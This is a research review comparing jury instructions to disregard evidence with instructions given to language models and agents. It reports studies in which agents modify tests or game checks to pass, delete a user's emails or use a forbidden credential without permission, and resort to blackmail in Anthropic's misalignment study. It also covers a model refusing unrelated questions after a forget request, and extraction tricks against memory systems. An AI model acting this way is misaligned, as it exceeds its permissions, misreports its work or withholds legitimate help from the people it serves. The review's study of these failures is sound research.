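More direct evidence comes from later studies of anchoring, which tested whether models can ignore a number they have seen. Anchoring had distorted the damages that judges awarded in Wistrich and colleagues' study.

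Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, tested models that are now old, using questions from a prediction game called Play the Future. One question was what the temperature in Ottawa would be the following Sunday. The prompt gave the previous Sunday's temperature, 68°F, and then another player's forecast of either 60°F or 76°F. Without a forecast, GPT-4 answered 68°F.

GPT-4's answers to the two versions differed by 12.7°F on average. The difference would have been zero if the forecasts had no influence and 16°F if the model had copied them. When Lou and Sun added an instruction to ignore the forecast, the difference was 13.9°F.

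Lou and Sun asked 12 questions with forecasts of this kind. Without the instruction, the gap between GPT-4's answers averaged 88% of the gap between the forecasts, and with the instruction it averaged 89%. For GPT-4o, the average rose from 78% to 88%. The gap would be zero without forecasts, so the share removed was about 0 for GPT-4 and −0.13 for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o result is weak evidence that the instruction backfired, because three of the 12 questions account for the whole increase.

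The wording may also have undermined the instruction by calling the forecast "an answer from a PTF expert", when the forecast itself came with only a first name, such as Tom or Sally. A judge who told jurors to disregard the testimony of "a leading expert" might have the same problem.

#### An earlier grade

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) is a study of models that grade text. Companies often use one model to check another's work and send the work back for revision if it fails. The prompt for the next check may still contain the old score, although the grading model should judge the new version on its own merits.

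The researchers had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt also said the text was a revision and gave an earlier score, which was really a random number below 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average in this condition. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points, and the proportion of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B's scores hardly changed.

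Kapetanovic and colleagues then tested a warning on GPT-4.1, using one summary. They told the model to disregard any earlier scores, attempt numbers or information about revisions, adding that these "MUST NOT influence your judgment." They also gave the warning when there was no earlier score to disregard, which is essential for interpreting the result.

| | No earlier score | Earlier score | Difference |
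|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 |

The warning made the model more generous in general, raising the score by about a quarter of a point even when there was nothing to disregard. The earlier score still lowered the result by as much as before. The usual formula doesn't account for this because it leaves out the bottom-left figure. With N = 4.245, M = 3.817 and I = 4.043, it gives a share removed of 0.53, which would suggest partial compliance. Comparing the two differences instead gives 1 − 0.457/0.429, or −0.07.

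An instruction can therefore seem to work because it happens to push judgments against the bias. An experiment with only N, M and I can't detect this. Sandberg and colleagues' package of measures for jurors may have worked the same way.

Without the warning, GPT-4.1 scored the text about 0.27 points higher for each extra point in the earlier score. With the warning, the size of the earlier score had no effect, but including an earlier score still lowered the new one. Perhaps the model stopped using the number but still marked the text down as a revision of something that had failed.

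#### An earlier label

The warning worked better when GPT-4.1 had to choose a category. Kapetanovic and colleagues had the model sort 441 messages into three categories. The messages came from a system that checks whether marketing campaigns follow the rules. The prompt sometimes included a wrong label, presented as an earlier decision. For about half of the messages, an older AI classifier had made that mistake. The classifier had labelled the others correctly, so the researchers picked a wrong label for them at random.

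| Wrong label in the prompt | Fall in correct answers, no warning | Fall in correct answers, with warning | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked at random | 7.8 points | 0.0 points | 1 |
| The classifier's real mistake | 10.4 points | 7.2 points | 0.30 |

These figures compare each prompt with its own baseline, so they account for any general effect of the warning. The first row suggests full compliance, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the change under the warning that runs from a fall of 5.0 points to a rise of 4.6. The wrong label still had some influence on individual messages. With the warning, the model labelled 163 messages correctly when the prompt contained no earlier label, and it switched to the wrong label on seven of them when the prompt included it. Without the warning, it switched on 17 of 167.

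The old classifier's real mistakes may have been harder to disregard than the random labels because they were more plausible. Even when the prompt didn't include a label, GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong answer as the old classifier 66% of the time and matched the random label 11% of the time. Jurors probably also find excluded evidence harder to disregard when it fits what they already suspect.

Almost the same warning, given to one model, had effects ranging from roughly none to full compliance. Kapetanovic and colleagues reasonably conclude that a developer has to test such a warning on the particular model and task. Their scoring result is especially narrow because it is based on many repetitions of one text.

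Even without a warning, models sometimes disregard information in a prompt. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research in which models grading answers often ignored a reference answer that was wrong. It also cites a study in which models reviewing code missed more flaws after reading false assurances that the code was safe, and instructions did not reliably fix this.

#### Does reasoning help?

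People who take time to think can sometimes correct a hasty first impression, so models that reason before answering might resist anchors better. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested 11 models on 100 questions. Some questions first asked whether the answer was higher or lower than a number, such as whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords. Others opened with an irrelevant number, such as a slot machine stopping on 114 before a question about a pelican's weight.

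By Huang and colleagues' criteria, the anchor clearly affected the answers to 22% of the questions for Qwen3-235B and 25% for DeepSeek-R1, both of which reasoned before answering. The figure was 27% for GPT-4o, which answered without reasoning first, and about 60% for the smallest model. The researchers report that no remedy they tried removed the effect, but that reasoning reduced it most.

The comparison between models is weak evidence that reasoning helps, because the reasoning models were also large and capable in other ways, and they did only slightly better than GPT-4o. Kapetanovic and colleagues kept the model the same and required GPT-4.1 to analyse the summary step by step before scoring it, which increased the effect of the earlier score from 0.43 to 0.63 points. The two findings are compatible, because GPT-4.1 isn't trained to reason at length as DeepSeek-R1 is, but asking a model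 to think step by step is not a dependable remedy.

Lou and Sun had more success when they gave GPT-4 both forecasts, one on each side of its original answer. Its answers then returned almost exactly to the original, averaging 68.5°F for the Ottawa question. Their opposite influences could have cancelled out, so this doesn't show that the model ignored the forecasts. When both forecasts lay on the same side, the answers stayed well away from the original.

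### Ignoring information that is out of date

Sometimes the information a model should ignore is an old version of what it needs. A patient's record might give a blood pressure of 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 on discharge. A model asked for the latest reading must ignore the first two.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, turned this into a much harder test. Their prompts contained 46 categories, such as "tools" and "landform", and repeatedly assigned each one a new word. "Tools" might be "plunger", then "ruler", then "hammer". Each category had between 3 and 400 updates, and the updates for different categories came in random order. At the end, the model had to give the latest word for every category.

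Accuracy fell by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the number of updates doubled. Medium-sized models started with perfect scores, but almost all dropped to about 0% at 400 updates, while the largest models still did fairly well. Most wrong answers were earlier words from the right category, but at the highest numbers of updates the models increasingly gave words that had never appeared.

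Long prompts are generally harder for models, so Wang and Sun also kept the length fixed and varied how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was right nearly 100% of the time with two categories and less than 5% of the time with all 46. Prompt length alone therefore can't explain the failures.

Inserting instructions into the stream of updates that told the models to forget what had come before, or to focus on what followed, brought only marginal improvements. Psychologists have found that people do benefit from being told to give earlier material less priority.

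Unwillingness probably doesn't explain the failures, because the task gives the models no reason to prefer "plunger" to "hammer". The extra instructions also added almost no information, since the question already asked for the current word. Repeating a request is unlikely to help when a model has understood it but can't carry it out.

The prompt contains 400 updates to each of 46 categories, or 18,400 words to keep apart, so a model that fails this test might still be able to set aside a single outdated fact. The models tested are from 2025 or earlier, and size made a large difference, so current models would probably do better.

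### Asking an AI system to forget

Users also ask AI assistants to forget things, such as a home address or a medical record. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 50 invented conversations, each spread over several sessions. The conversations contain 135 requests to forget, each concerning a single fact, a period of time, a whole subject such as health, or a conclusion that one could infer from other facts.

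Each conversation has a second version, condition M, that replaces the request with small talk and is otherwise identical. A system that never stored the address would seem to have forgotten it, so Xie and colleagues generally gave credit for forgetting only if the same system could recall the fact in condition M.

They tested six memory systems, which store information from past conversations and retrieve it when it seems relevant. They also tested models with the whole conversation in the prompt, which is closest to the juror's position because the model has the information in front of it and can only follow the instruction. The table shows how often each system forgot what the user wanted it to forget, and how often it kept unrelated facts:

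| System | Forgot, GPT-5.6-Luna | Kept other facts, GPT-5.6-Luna | Forgot, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kept other facts, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation in the prompt | 26.8% | 73.3% | 53.6% | 46.0% |
| Naive RAG | 14.7% | 67.3% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| LangMem | 37.9% | 20.0% | 40.6% | 74.0% |
| Mem0 | 8.5% | 80.0% | 17.0% | 86.7% |
| A-MEM | 33.0% | 59.3% | 29.5% | 54.0% |
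| LightMem | 17.9% | 88.0% | 12.9% | 94.0% |
| SimpleMem | 16.1% | 82.7% | 17.9% | 84.7% |

With the whole conversation in the prompt and no request to forget, GPT-5.6-Luna recalled 84.4% of the facts and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash recalled 75.0%. Assuming neither model could have produced a fact that never came up, the share removed was roughly 0.32 (26.8/84.4) for GPT-5.6-Luna and 0.71 (53.6/75.0) for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. These shares are approximate, partly because Xie and colleagues used a different scoring method for requests to replace an old fact with a new one.

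The 0.71 also overstates how well DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did. The model failed to recall more than half of the unrelated facts, and in 66 of those 81 failures it said it didn't have the information. It seems to have treated a request to forget one thing as a reason to refuse questions about others. A jury that ignored most of the prosecution's case along with the wiretap would not be following the judge's instruction either.

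The memory systems mostly failed because the request never led to a deletion. Naive RAG, for example, stores each message for later retrieval and cannot delete any of them, so it keeps "please forget my address" alongside the address. That is a fault in the software around the model, and it provides little evidence about whether a model can disregard what it reads.

Xie and colleagues also tried to extract facts the systems were supposed to have forgotten, using indirect questions, role play, yes-or-no guesses and other tricks. No system resisted more than 36% of the time. When asked to replace an old fact, every system using either of the two models in the table gave the new value at least 62% of the time, but the same tricks usually still got them to reveal the old one.

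No system fully satisfied more than 1.5% of the requests, and most satisfied none. This standard is very strict because a system had to answer every question correctly, both about the request and about unrelated facts, and each request had about fifteen questions on average. A system that answered each question correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about a fifth of requests. The separate scores are more informative than this pass rate, and they show partial compliance that a determined questioner can usually undo.

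### Deleting the information instead

A developer can delete the information from a model's prompt and run it again, but a judge can't remove the wiretap from a juror's memory. The second run produces condition N for the same decision-maker and case, whereas a jury experiment can only compare averages between groups of different people. The developer can then see whether the information changed this particular decision, or simply use the answer from the run without it. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore recommend leaving irrelevant scores and labels out of the prompt where possible.

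Deletion works only if it also removes what the model derived from the information. Some memory systems keep the original message, a list of facts extracted from it and a condensed summary, so deleting one leaves the others. A conclusion may also remain after the evidence behind it is deleted. In some of Bessis and colleagues' trials, GPT-4o had to rate the defendant's guilt halfway through the case as well as at the end. Its final ratings were higher than when it rated guilt only at the end, whichever side's evidence came first. If a developer deleted a confession from the prompt but left in a guilt rating the model gave after reading it, the confession could still affect the verdict through that rating.

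Sometimes the information has a legitimate use, as when jurors may consider a robbery defendant's old conviction only in judging his honesty. A developer could in principle give the conviction to one model that rates the defendant's credibility and withhold it from another that weighs the rest of the evidence. The second model would need the credibility rating to reach a verdict, but its input wouldn't mention that the defendant had stolen before.

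## Telling AI agents not to take an action

Deleting information from a prompt stops a model from using it, but deletion can also remove a rule the model should still follow. This is a particular risk with AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them search files, run commands, send emails or change a database. Software carries out the action the model chooses, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again, sometimes for hundreds of steps.

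A ban on an action may be followed by thousands of lines of files and test results before it matters. It can also conflict with the task. A writer can usually find another word for a forbidden one, but an agent told to make a program pass its tests without changing the tests may have no honest way to do it. Mistakes can also do more damage, since a user can cut a stray em dash from an essay but may not be able to recover deleted files.

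Suppose a user tells an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to delete any until she says so, and it deletes some anyway. The agent may have forgotten the rule, meaning that the rule has dropped out of its prompt or is still there but no longer has much effect. It may have misread the rule, perhaps by taking "continue" as permission to delete. Or it may have overridden the rule, deleting the emails to finish the job even though it still had the rule and understood it.

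Experiments can help tell these failures apart. If repeating the rule stops the violations, the agent had probably forgotten it. If explaining the rule more clearly stops them, the agent had probably misread it. If neither works, the agent is more likely to be overriding the rule.

### Prohibitions in long conversations

In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) had 12 models investigate a simulated server fault. Early in the conversation, each model read a policy file with eight formatting rules, five that forbade something and three that required something. Later, at a turn between the 5th and 25th, the user asked for a long incident report, and a program checked it against every rule.

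Gamage recorded the results rule by rule for only four of the models. The table shows how often the two with the clearest decline followed each rule, with 30 conversations behind each figure:

| Rule | Mistral Large 3, turn 5 | Mistral Large 3, turn 25 | Qwen 3.5, turn 5 | Qwen 3.5, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bullet points | 73% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 53% | 100% | 93% |
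| No headers | 100% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| No first person | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |
| Never use "however" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End with an audit tag | 100% | 100% | 47% | 33% |

The paper concludes that models become less likely to follow prohibitions over time but keep following requirements. Its table supports a narrower claim, because most of the decline comes from the ban on bullet points, which models probably tend to use in incident reports. Compliance with several other bans stayed high, and Qwen broke the rule about the audit tag far more often than most of the bans. Of the other two models, Gemma 4 31B followed almost every rule at every stage. Nemotron's compliance with the bullet point ban fell from 77% at turn 5 to 43% at turn 10, then rose to 63% at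 turn 25.

The number of turns may matter less than the amount of text. In another version of the experiment, Gamage gave the models descriptions of 20 extra tools, which added about 10,000 tokens. Even at turn 5, this lowered compliance with the bullet point ban from 73% to 50% for Mistral and from 60% to 10% for Qwen. Gamage thinks a rule gets a smaller share of the model's attention as the prompt grows.

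The experiment can't rule out another explanation, that models may be imitating their own earlier replies. Each reply that includes the incident number or uses bullet points gives the model another example to copy. If so, the model breaks the ban more because it copies its earlier violations than because it forgets the instruction.

Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, found almost the opposite pattern within single replies. Three models received a formatting rule along with extra work, such as arithmetic problems. They mostly kept following bans on commas or particular words, but compliance with an instruction to end on an exact phrase fell by 50 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and by 17 for the other two models. The study used only six prompts for each type of rule, so the sizes of these drops are uncertain, but they count against the idea that models always break prohibitions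 first.

Whether a rule goes against a model's habits may better predict whether the model follows it. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on coding tasks and reran tasks without certain rules to see what the models would have done anyway (condition N in the terms used for prohibitions on words). Overall, the models followed between 72% and 86% of the rules that applied. Every model scored 3.6 to 7.4 points lower on rules that opposed its habits than it did overall. Huang and colleagues also report that failures were concentrated among rules that demanded an action, which fits Mittal's results better than Gamage's.

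None of Gamage's rules concerned anything dangerous. Gamage argues that "never use bullet points" has the same structure as "never reveal a password", but developers train models to protect passwords and don't train them to avoid bullet points. Models might therefore follow the password rule much more reliably in a long conversation.

### When a summary drops the rule

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When an agent's history approaches the limit, the software usually has a model summarise the work so far, then replaces the history with the summary. Developers call this compaction. If the summary leaves out a rule, the rule is no longer in the text the agent's model reads.

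*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on nine tasks, each with a rule such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. After some unrelated work, the user asked the model to do what the rule forbade.

| What the agent had in its prompt | Average violation rate | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| No rule (N) | 47% | |
| The full history, including the rule | 0% | 1 |
| A summary of the history | 30% | 0.36 |

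The ban prevented every violation until the software summarised the conversation, but only about a third of them afterwards. Results after the summary varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 each broke the rules in 59% of sessions, Gemini-3.5-flash in 4% and GLM-5.1 in none.

DeepSeek's 59% violation rate is also higher than its 37% rate with no rule. Chen takes this as a sign that stating a rule and then losing it can be worse than never stating it. But the rates come from 16 and 10 violations in 27 sessions each, so the difference could be due to chance.

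The evidence that forgetting caused the violations is much stronger. GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time when Chen gave it a summary that left the rule out, but never when the same summary included it. It also never broke the rule when given an unsummarised history of about 5,900 tokens, so the length of the conversation didn't cause the violations.

In another test, one model wrote the summary and another acted on it. The violation rate was between 7% and 13% with GLM-5.1's summaries, whichever model acted, and between 33% and 93% with DeepSeek's. GLM-5.1 broke the rules 53% of the time when it worked from DeepSeek's summaries. A developer who tests only how well the acting model obeys rules could therefore miss the main source of failure.

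Shorter summaries also led to more violations. When Chen reduced the maximum summary length from 300 words to 15, the violation rate rose from 7% to 28%. The main experiment also used a tight limit, so its 30% violation rate might have been lower with longer summaries.

Summaries raised violations of company rules, such as a spending limit, by an average of 50 percentage points, but raised violations of basic safety rules by only 6. Models tend to refuse a request for a customer's social security number even when nobody has told them to, so losing that rule has less effect.

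The effect of summaries also depends on where the rule appears. Summaries caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system prompt, which such software normally keeps intact, but they raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user's message. Chen proposes storing rules separately and adding them back after every summary, which reduced violations to 0% in the main experiment. In a further test with three models, the agents still completed 99% of permitted actions.

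#### The inbox experiment

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on a reported incident in which an agent deleted a user's emails. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to go through an inbox and suggest what to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to." Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the software summarised it, and a message such as "continue" restarted the agent.

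The agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions before the summary, but deleted emails without permission in 30 of them afterwards. These two figures aren't quite comparable, because the agent received the message to continue only after the summary. A better comparison is between summaries that kept the rule and summaries that lost it:

| What happened to the rule | Sessions | Sessions with unauthorised deletions |
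|---|---|---|
| The summary kept it | 25 | 2 (8%) |
| The summary dropped it | 75 | 28 (37%) |

Wang and colleagues then repeated the second half of each session, this time restating the rule in the message that told the agent to continue. The number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13, so forgetting probably explains more than half of the original 30. It can't easily explain the remaining 13, because the rule was in the latest message. In one session that the researchers describe, the summary had changed the task to deleting promotional and spam emails. An agent with that summary and the restated rule has conflicting accounts of what the user wants. It might wrongly conclude that the rule no longer applies, or ignore the rule to finish the job.

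The same researchers tested a range of instructions and methods of shortening a conversation. On average, only 17% of the instructions survived the shortening. Some of these conversations were very artificial. In the chat version, the researchers joined about 128 unrelated conversations and put the instruction in the first message, so a summariser might reasonably have treated it as out of date. But the survival rate was also low for 126 constraints that people had written in real software projects. No method kept more than 28.6% of them.

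#### Real coding sessions

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found a much higher survival rate in 44 sessions between real users and a coding agent. The users had given 269 instructions before a summary, and the summaries kept 81% of them. The losses were uneven:

| Type of instruction | Share that the summary dropped |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
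| How to do the work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

The summaries lost instructions about how to work almost as often as they lost prohibitions, so negative wording doesn't seem to be the main problem. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on what the agent needs to continue. An agent can continue without knowing that it mustn't touch a certain folder. If the summary drops part of the design, the agent can often recover it from the files it has already written, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

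They also tested whether summaries kept rules against cheating in long programming tasks. Agents had to rebuild an existing program without copying it, going online, or wrapping the original in new code. On average, GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries left out 2.73 of these three rules, GPT-5.4's left out 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6's left out 0.51. Agents lost more rules as they summarized earlier summaries, even though the software's instructions were to keep constraints.

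### Rules files

Developers can avoid repeating instructions to a coding agent in every conversation by putting them in a rules file, a text file in the project's folder with a name such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The agent's software can load the file automatically, but this doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it.

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested one such file on four coding agents and published the design and analysis code in advance. Some runs had the rules file, some a neutral file of about the same length, and some no file. The agents were recent and included Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex CLI running GPT-6.1 Sol.

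In one of the tests, the access token for the job did not work, and a more powerful token lay in a file that the agent didn't need. The rules file told agents never to use a credential they had not been given for the task. Three of the agents took this test, and the table shows how often the forbidden token reached the service:

| Agent | No file | Neutral file | Rules file |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 5 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
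| Claude Code | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Codex CLI | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The rule seems to have changed OpenCode's behaviour. With the rules file in place, OpenCode tried to use a forbidden token once, but a filter blocked the request. Counting that attempt, the share removed was 0.8. The neutral file made little difference, which suggests that the rule's content mattered, not just the presence of a file. Dhuri cautions that five runs are too few to prove this, and this was one of many secondary measures. Claude Code and Codex CLI showed no such behaviour for the rule to prevent.

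The same file caused a different problem for Codex CLI. One of the file's rules required certain requests to carry a unique key, which stops a server from processing the same payment twice. Codex CLI applied this rule even to requests where the task had not asked for a key. Its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

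The agent seems to have misread the rule, though Dhuri considers its interpretation defensible because another instruction in the file was to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. The rule was a requirement, but a ban can be just as ambiguous. An agent that reads "don't touch the payment code" very strictly might refuse to fix a spelling mistake in it.

The experiment was also meant to test whether a rules file stops agents from crossing other boundaries, such as using an address marked "do not use". Dhuri planned to run the agents with and without the filter that blocks forbidden requests. But a script error, which the paper discloses, left the filter on in three of the four boundary tests, both for the runs with the rules file and for those with no file. Those runs show how often the agents tried to cross a boundary, but not how often they would have succeeded. The agents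 made three attempts in 45 runs without the rules file and two in 45 with it, far too few to tell whether the file helped.

#### Guidelines that made some behaviour worse

*SWE-Misbehavior* tested a broader set of guidelines. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Misbehavior*, measured how often coding agents did things like deleting files that nobody had asked them to delete. They ran the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in two agent programs, smolagents and OpenHands, with and without a set of written rules about staying within the task. These are some of their results:

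| Problem | smolagents, no rules | smolagents, rules | OpenHands, no rules | OpenHands, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted files without being asked | 3.3% | 5.0% | 7.0% | 4.5% |
| Created files without being asked | 6.7% | 7.6% | 6.4% | 7.2% |
| Changed the computer's setup unnecessarily | 6.5% | 8.3% | 26.2% | 17.6% |
| Read too few or too many files | 52.2% | 39.3% | 59.9% | 56.1% |
| Failed to do the task | 32.1% | 44.0% | 40.1% | 46.9% |
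| Average of all 11 measures | 12.8% | 13.0% | 18.2% | 17.0% |

With the rules, unrequested deletions rose by about half in smolagents and fell by about 36% in OpenHands. Both agents used the same model and rules, so the software around the model can apparently change the result. Some of the differences are small enough to be noise, but both agents failed at the task noticeably more often with the rules.

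Do and colleagues explain that a rule gives an agent information but doesn't change what its tools let it do. An agent told to change only one function can still easily damage the rest of the file if its only editing tool rewrites the whole file. They tested this explanation by giving the agents more precise tools and no written rules. The average problem rate fell to 10.5% in smolagents and 15.8% in OpenHands, which supports it.

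However, the tools also raised the rate of failed tasks in smolagents from 32.1% to 52.6%, and an agent that does less of its task may have fewer chances to do damage. The rules didn't test prohibitions alone either, since they included positive advice such as inspecting the relevant files first. Still, the results show that we can't assume adding sensible guidelines will make an agent safer.

### When the rule stands in the way of the task

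The clearest cases of agents overriding an instruction come from experiments in which they can't both reach their goal and obey the instruction. In Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, models with a lot of autonomy met obstacles to their goals in fictional companies, and some resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage. Telling them not to do this reduced the harmful behaviour but did not end it. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints an extract reporting that models disobeyed "straightforward safety instructions prohibiting the specific behavior in question".

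According to the extract, the harmful acts came from deliberate reasoning rather than confusion, and the models showed awareness of the ethical constraints they broke. This suggests that the models overrode their instructions rather than forgetting or misreading them. But Anthropic designed the scenarios to create a conflict, so the results don't show how often an agent would do the same in ordinary use.

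Programming tasks produce a more ordinary version of this conflict. An agent that can't write a working program may be able to change the tests so that a broken one passes. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes models doing this and similar things in tasks METR set. METR had tried the tasks on people and other agents to check that the instructions were clear.

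*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a small follow-up, tested whether better instructions would help. OpenAI's o3 cheated in all ten runs of one task. Clarifying the instructions didn't help, which is evidence against the idea that o3 cheated because it misread them. Adding an instruction with more information about the situation reduced cheating to three runs in ten. These are only a few runs of one task, but they suggest that a model that keeps cheating after one instruction may still respond to another.

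#### Tests that nobody can honestly pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured cheating more cleanly by altering existing coding tasks so that the tests contradicted the instructions. For example, the instructions might say that a function should return 2, while a test passed only if it returned 3. An agent could pass only by cheating, so its pass rate showed how often it cheated.

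Researchers tried four prompts on simple programming problems, all of which included the line "DO NOT MODIFY THE TESTS". With the two loosest prompts, GPT-5 and o3 each cheated more than 85% of the time. The strictest prompt also told the model to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to shape its code around the tests. With that prompt, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%.

The high rates under the loose prompts don't show that the models usually broke the ban, because a program can pass a test without changing it by recognising the test and returning the expected answer. This violates the ban's purpose but not its wording, and GPT-5 nearly stopped once the prompt prohibited it. The experiment also can't show how much difference the ban made, because every prompt included it.

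On larger software projects, the strict prompt worked less well. Switching from a looser prompt to the strict one lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. On these projects, the Claude models cheated mainly by modifying the tests, which the prompt explicitly forbade. Misreading doesn't explain this well, and forgetting seems unlikely because the ban was so prominent, though the experiment didn't test whether repeating it would have helped.

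Newer models still cheat. In Salle and colleagues' programming tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated in most of its runs on the rebuilding task, despite the three rules against it. Across their runs, cheating began before the first summary, while the rules were still in the prompt, so losing the rules can't have started it. They suggest that cheating might instead lead an agent to drop the rules, since an agent that is already cheating has little reason to copy the rule against it into its summary.

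METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* quotes its finding that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on METR's hardest tasks. This shows that agents still try to cheat, but it doesn't measure how much telling them not to would help.

Some of the cheating in *ImpossibleBench* may have come from how the software handled failure. The strict prompt included an instruction to stop if a test was faulty, but the software kept sending agents messages that their attempts had failed and that they should try again. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on the larger projects fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. This option reduced both models' cheating far more than the strict wording had reduced GPT-5's on the same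 projects, but it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

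## Rewording the prohibition, or training the behaviour instead

An agent that can flag an impossible task for a human has an alternative to cheating. Similarly, guides to writing prompts often recommend telling the model what to do rather than what to avoid. The advice matters to many developers, since about 31% of the prompts that *Prompts in the Wild* (2026) collected from software contain at least one negative instruction.

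### What the companies recommend

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* includes the tip "Tell Claude what to do instead of what not to do". The tip is in a section on formatting, and its example replaces a ban on markdown (symbols that produce headings, bold type and lists) with a request for "smoothly flowing prose paragraphs". Anthropic doesn't always follow the tip. Its sample prompt for getting prose contains "DO NOT use ordered lists". Elsewhere it recommends adding a reason to the instruction "NEVER use ellipses", but the improved version still forbids them.

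OpenAI's help page on prompts has a similar rule: "Instead of just saying what not to do, say what to do instead". The word "just" implies that the prohibition can stay, and it does in the page's example. The original customer service prompt forbids asking for a username or password. The improved version still tells the model not to ask for personal information, but adds that it should send the customer to a help article. If this works better, the reason may be the alternative or the extra detail, but it can't be the removal of the prohibition. OpenAI's newer guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, doesn't repeat the rule, and its sample prompts mix requests with prohibitions.

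Neither company presents test results with its advice, but the advice could still be right, and some of it is common sense. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) points out that "Do not make the answer verbose" doesn't specify how long the answer should be, while a request for three short bullet points does. The tutorial recommends stating quality goals positively and using prohibitions for hard limits, such as not deleting data without confirmation.

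### Two coding studies that seem to disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, reach almost the opposite conclusion to the companies. They collected 679 rules files containing 25,532 rules from GitHub, and ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 more than 5,000 times on real software bugs. They report that every rule that helped by itself was a prohibition, and every harmful rule was a positive instruction.

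This finding rests on much less data than those totals suggest. The researchers wrote 18 rules, gave the agent all of them, and then removed one at a time to see how many of 35 bugs it still fixed, for a total of 665 runs. They counted a rule as helpful or harmful if removing it changed the success rate by more than five percentage points, so a net change of two bugs was enough.

| Type of rule | Helpful | Harmful | Little or no effect |
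|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions (5) | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Positive instructions (13) | 0 | 4 | 9 |

The clearest result was for "Do not refactor unrelated code", which tells the agent not to reorganise code unrelated to the bug. Without this rule, the agent fixed seven fewer bugs (p = 0.016), but even this result would not be statistically significant after correcting for testing 18 rules. The evidence against positive instructions is weaker. Since 13 of the 18 rules were positive, four rules picked at random would all be positive about 23% of the time. Zhang and colleagues report p = 0.029 for the overall split, but that test leaves out the 11 rules with little effect. Their comparison of the effects of all the rules, without a cut-off, gave p of about 0.13.

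They also tried each rule alone on 17 bugs that the agent could usually fix. A ban on installing new software packages had been one of the three helpful rules in the first test, but it was among the three worst in this one. The agent failed on four bugs with the ban and two with no rules, so this difference could also be noise.

The study is also known for finding that random rules helped as much as expert ones. On a set of 58 bugs, the agent fixed 63.8% with either the researchers' own rules or rules files picked at random, and 50.0% with no rules. But when the researchers ran the agent without rules three more times for another experiment, it fixed 60.3% on average. Only two of their seven sets of rules beat that average, one matched it and four fell below it. Random and expert rules may have performed alike because neither helped much.

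Tang (2026), in *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, measured whether models followed their instructions, not whether the code worked. The models wrote code for 12 tasks, each with six constraints. They satisfied 99.8% of the ordinary constraints but only 90.5% of those that went against how they usually write code. Tang suggests that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y", presumably because a model given the latter has to suppress what it would otherwise write.

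The experiment doesn't test that suggestion. Of the 47 failures, 36 came from two constraints about CSS, the code that controls how a web page looks. Excluding those two, the models satisfied about 98% of the constraints that opposed their habits. One of the two also combined a request with a ban, telling the model to use one styling system and not another, so its failures can't show whether requests or bans are harder to follow.

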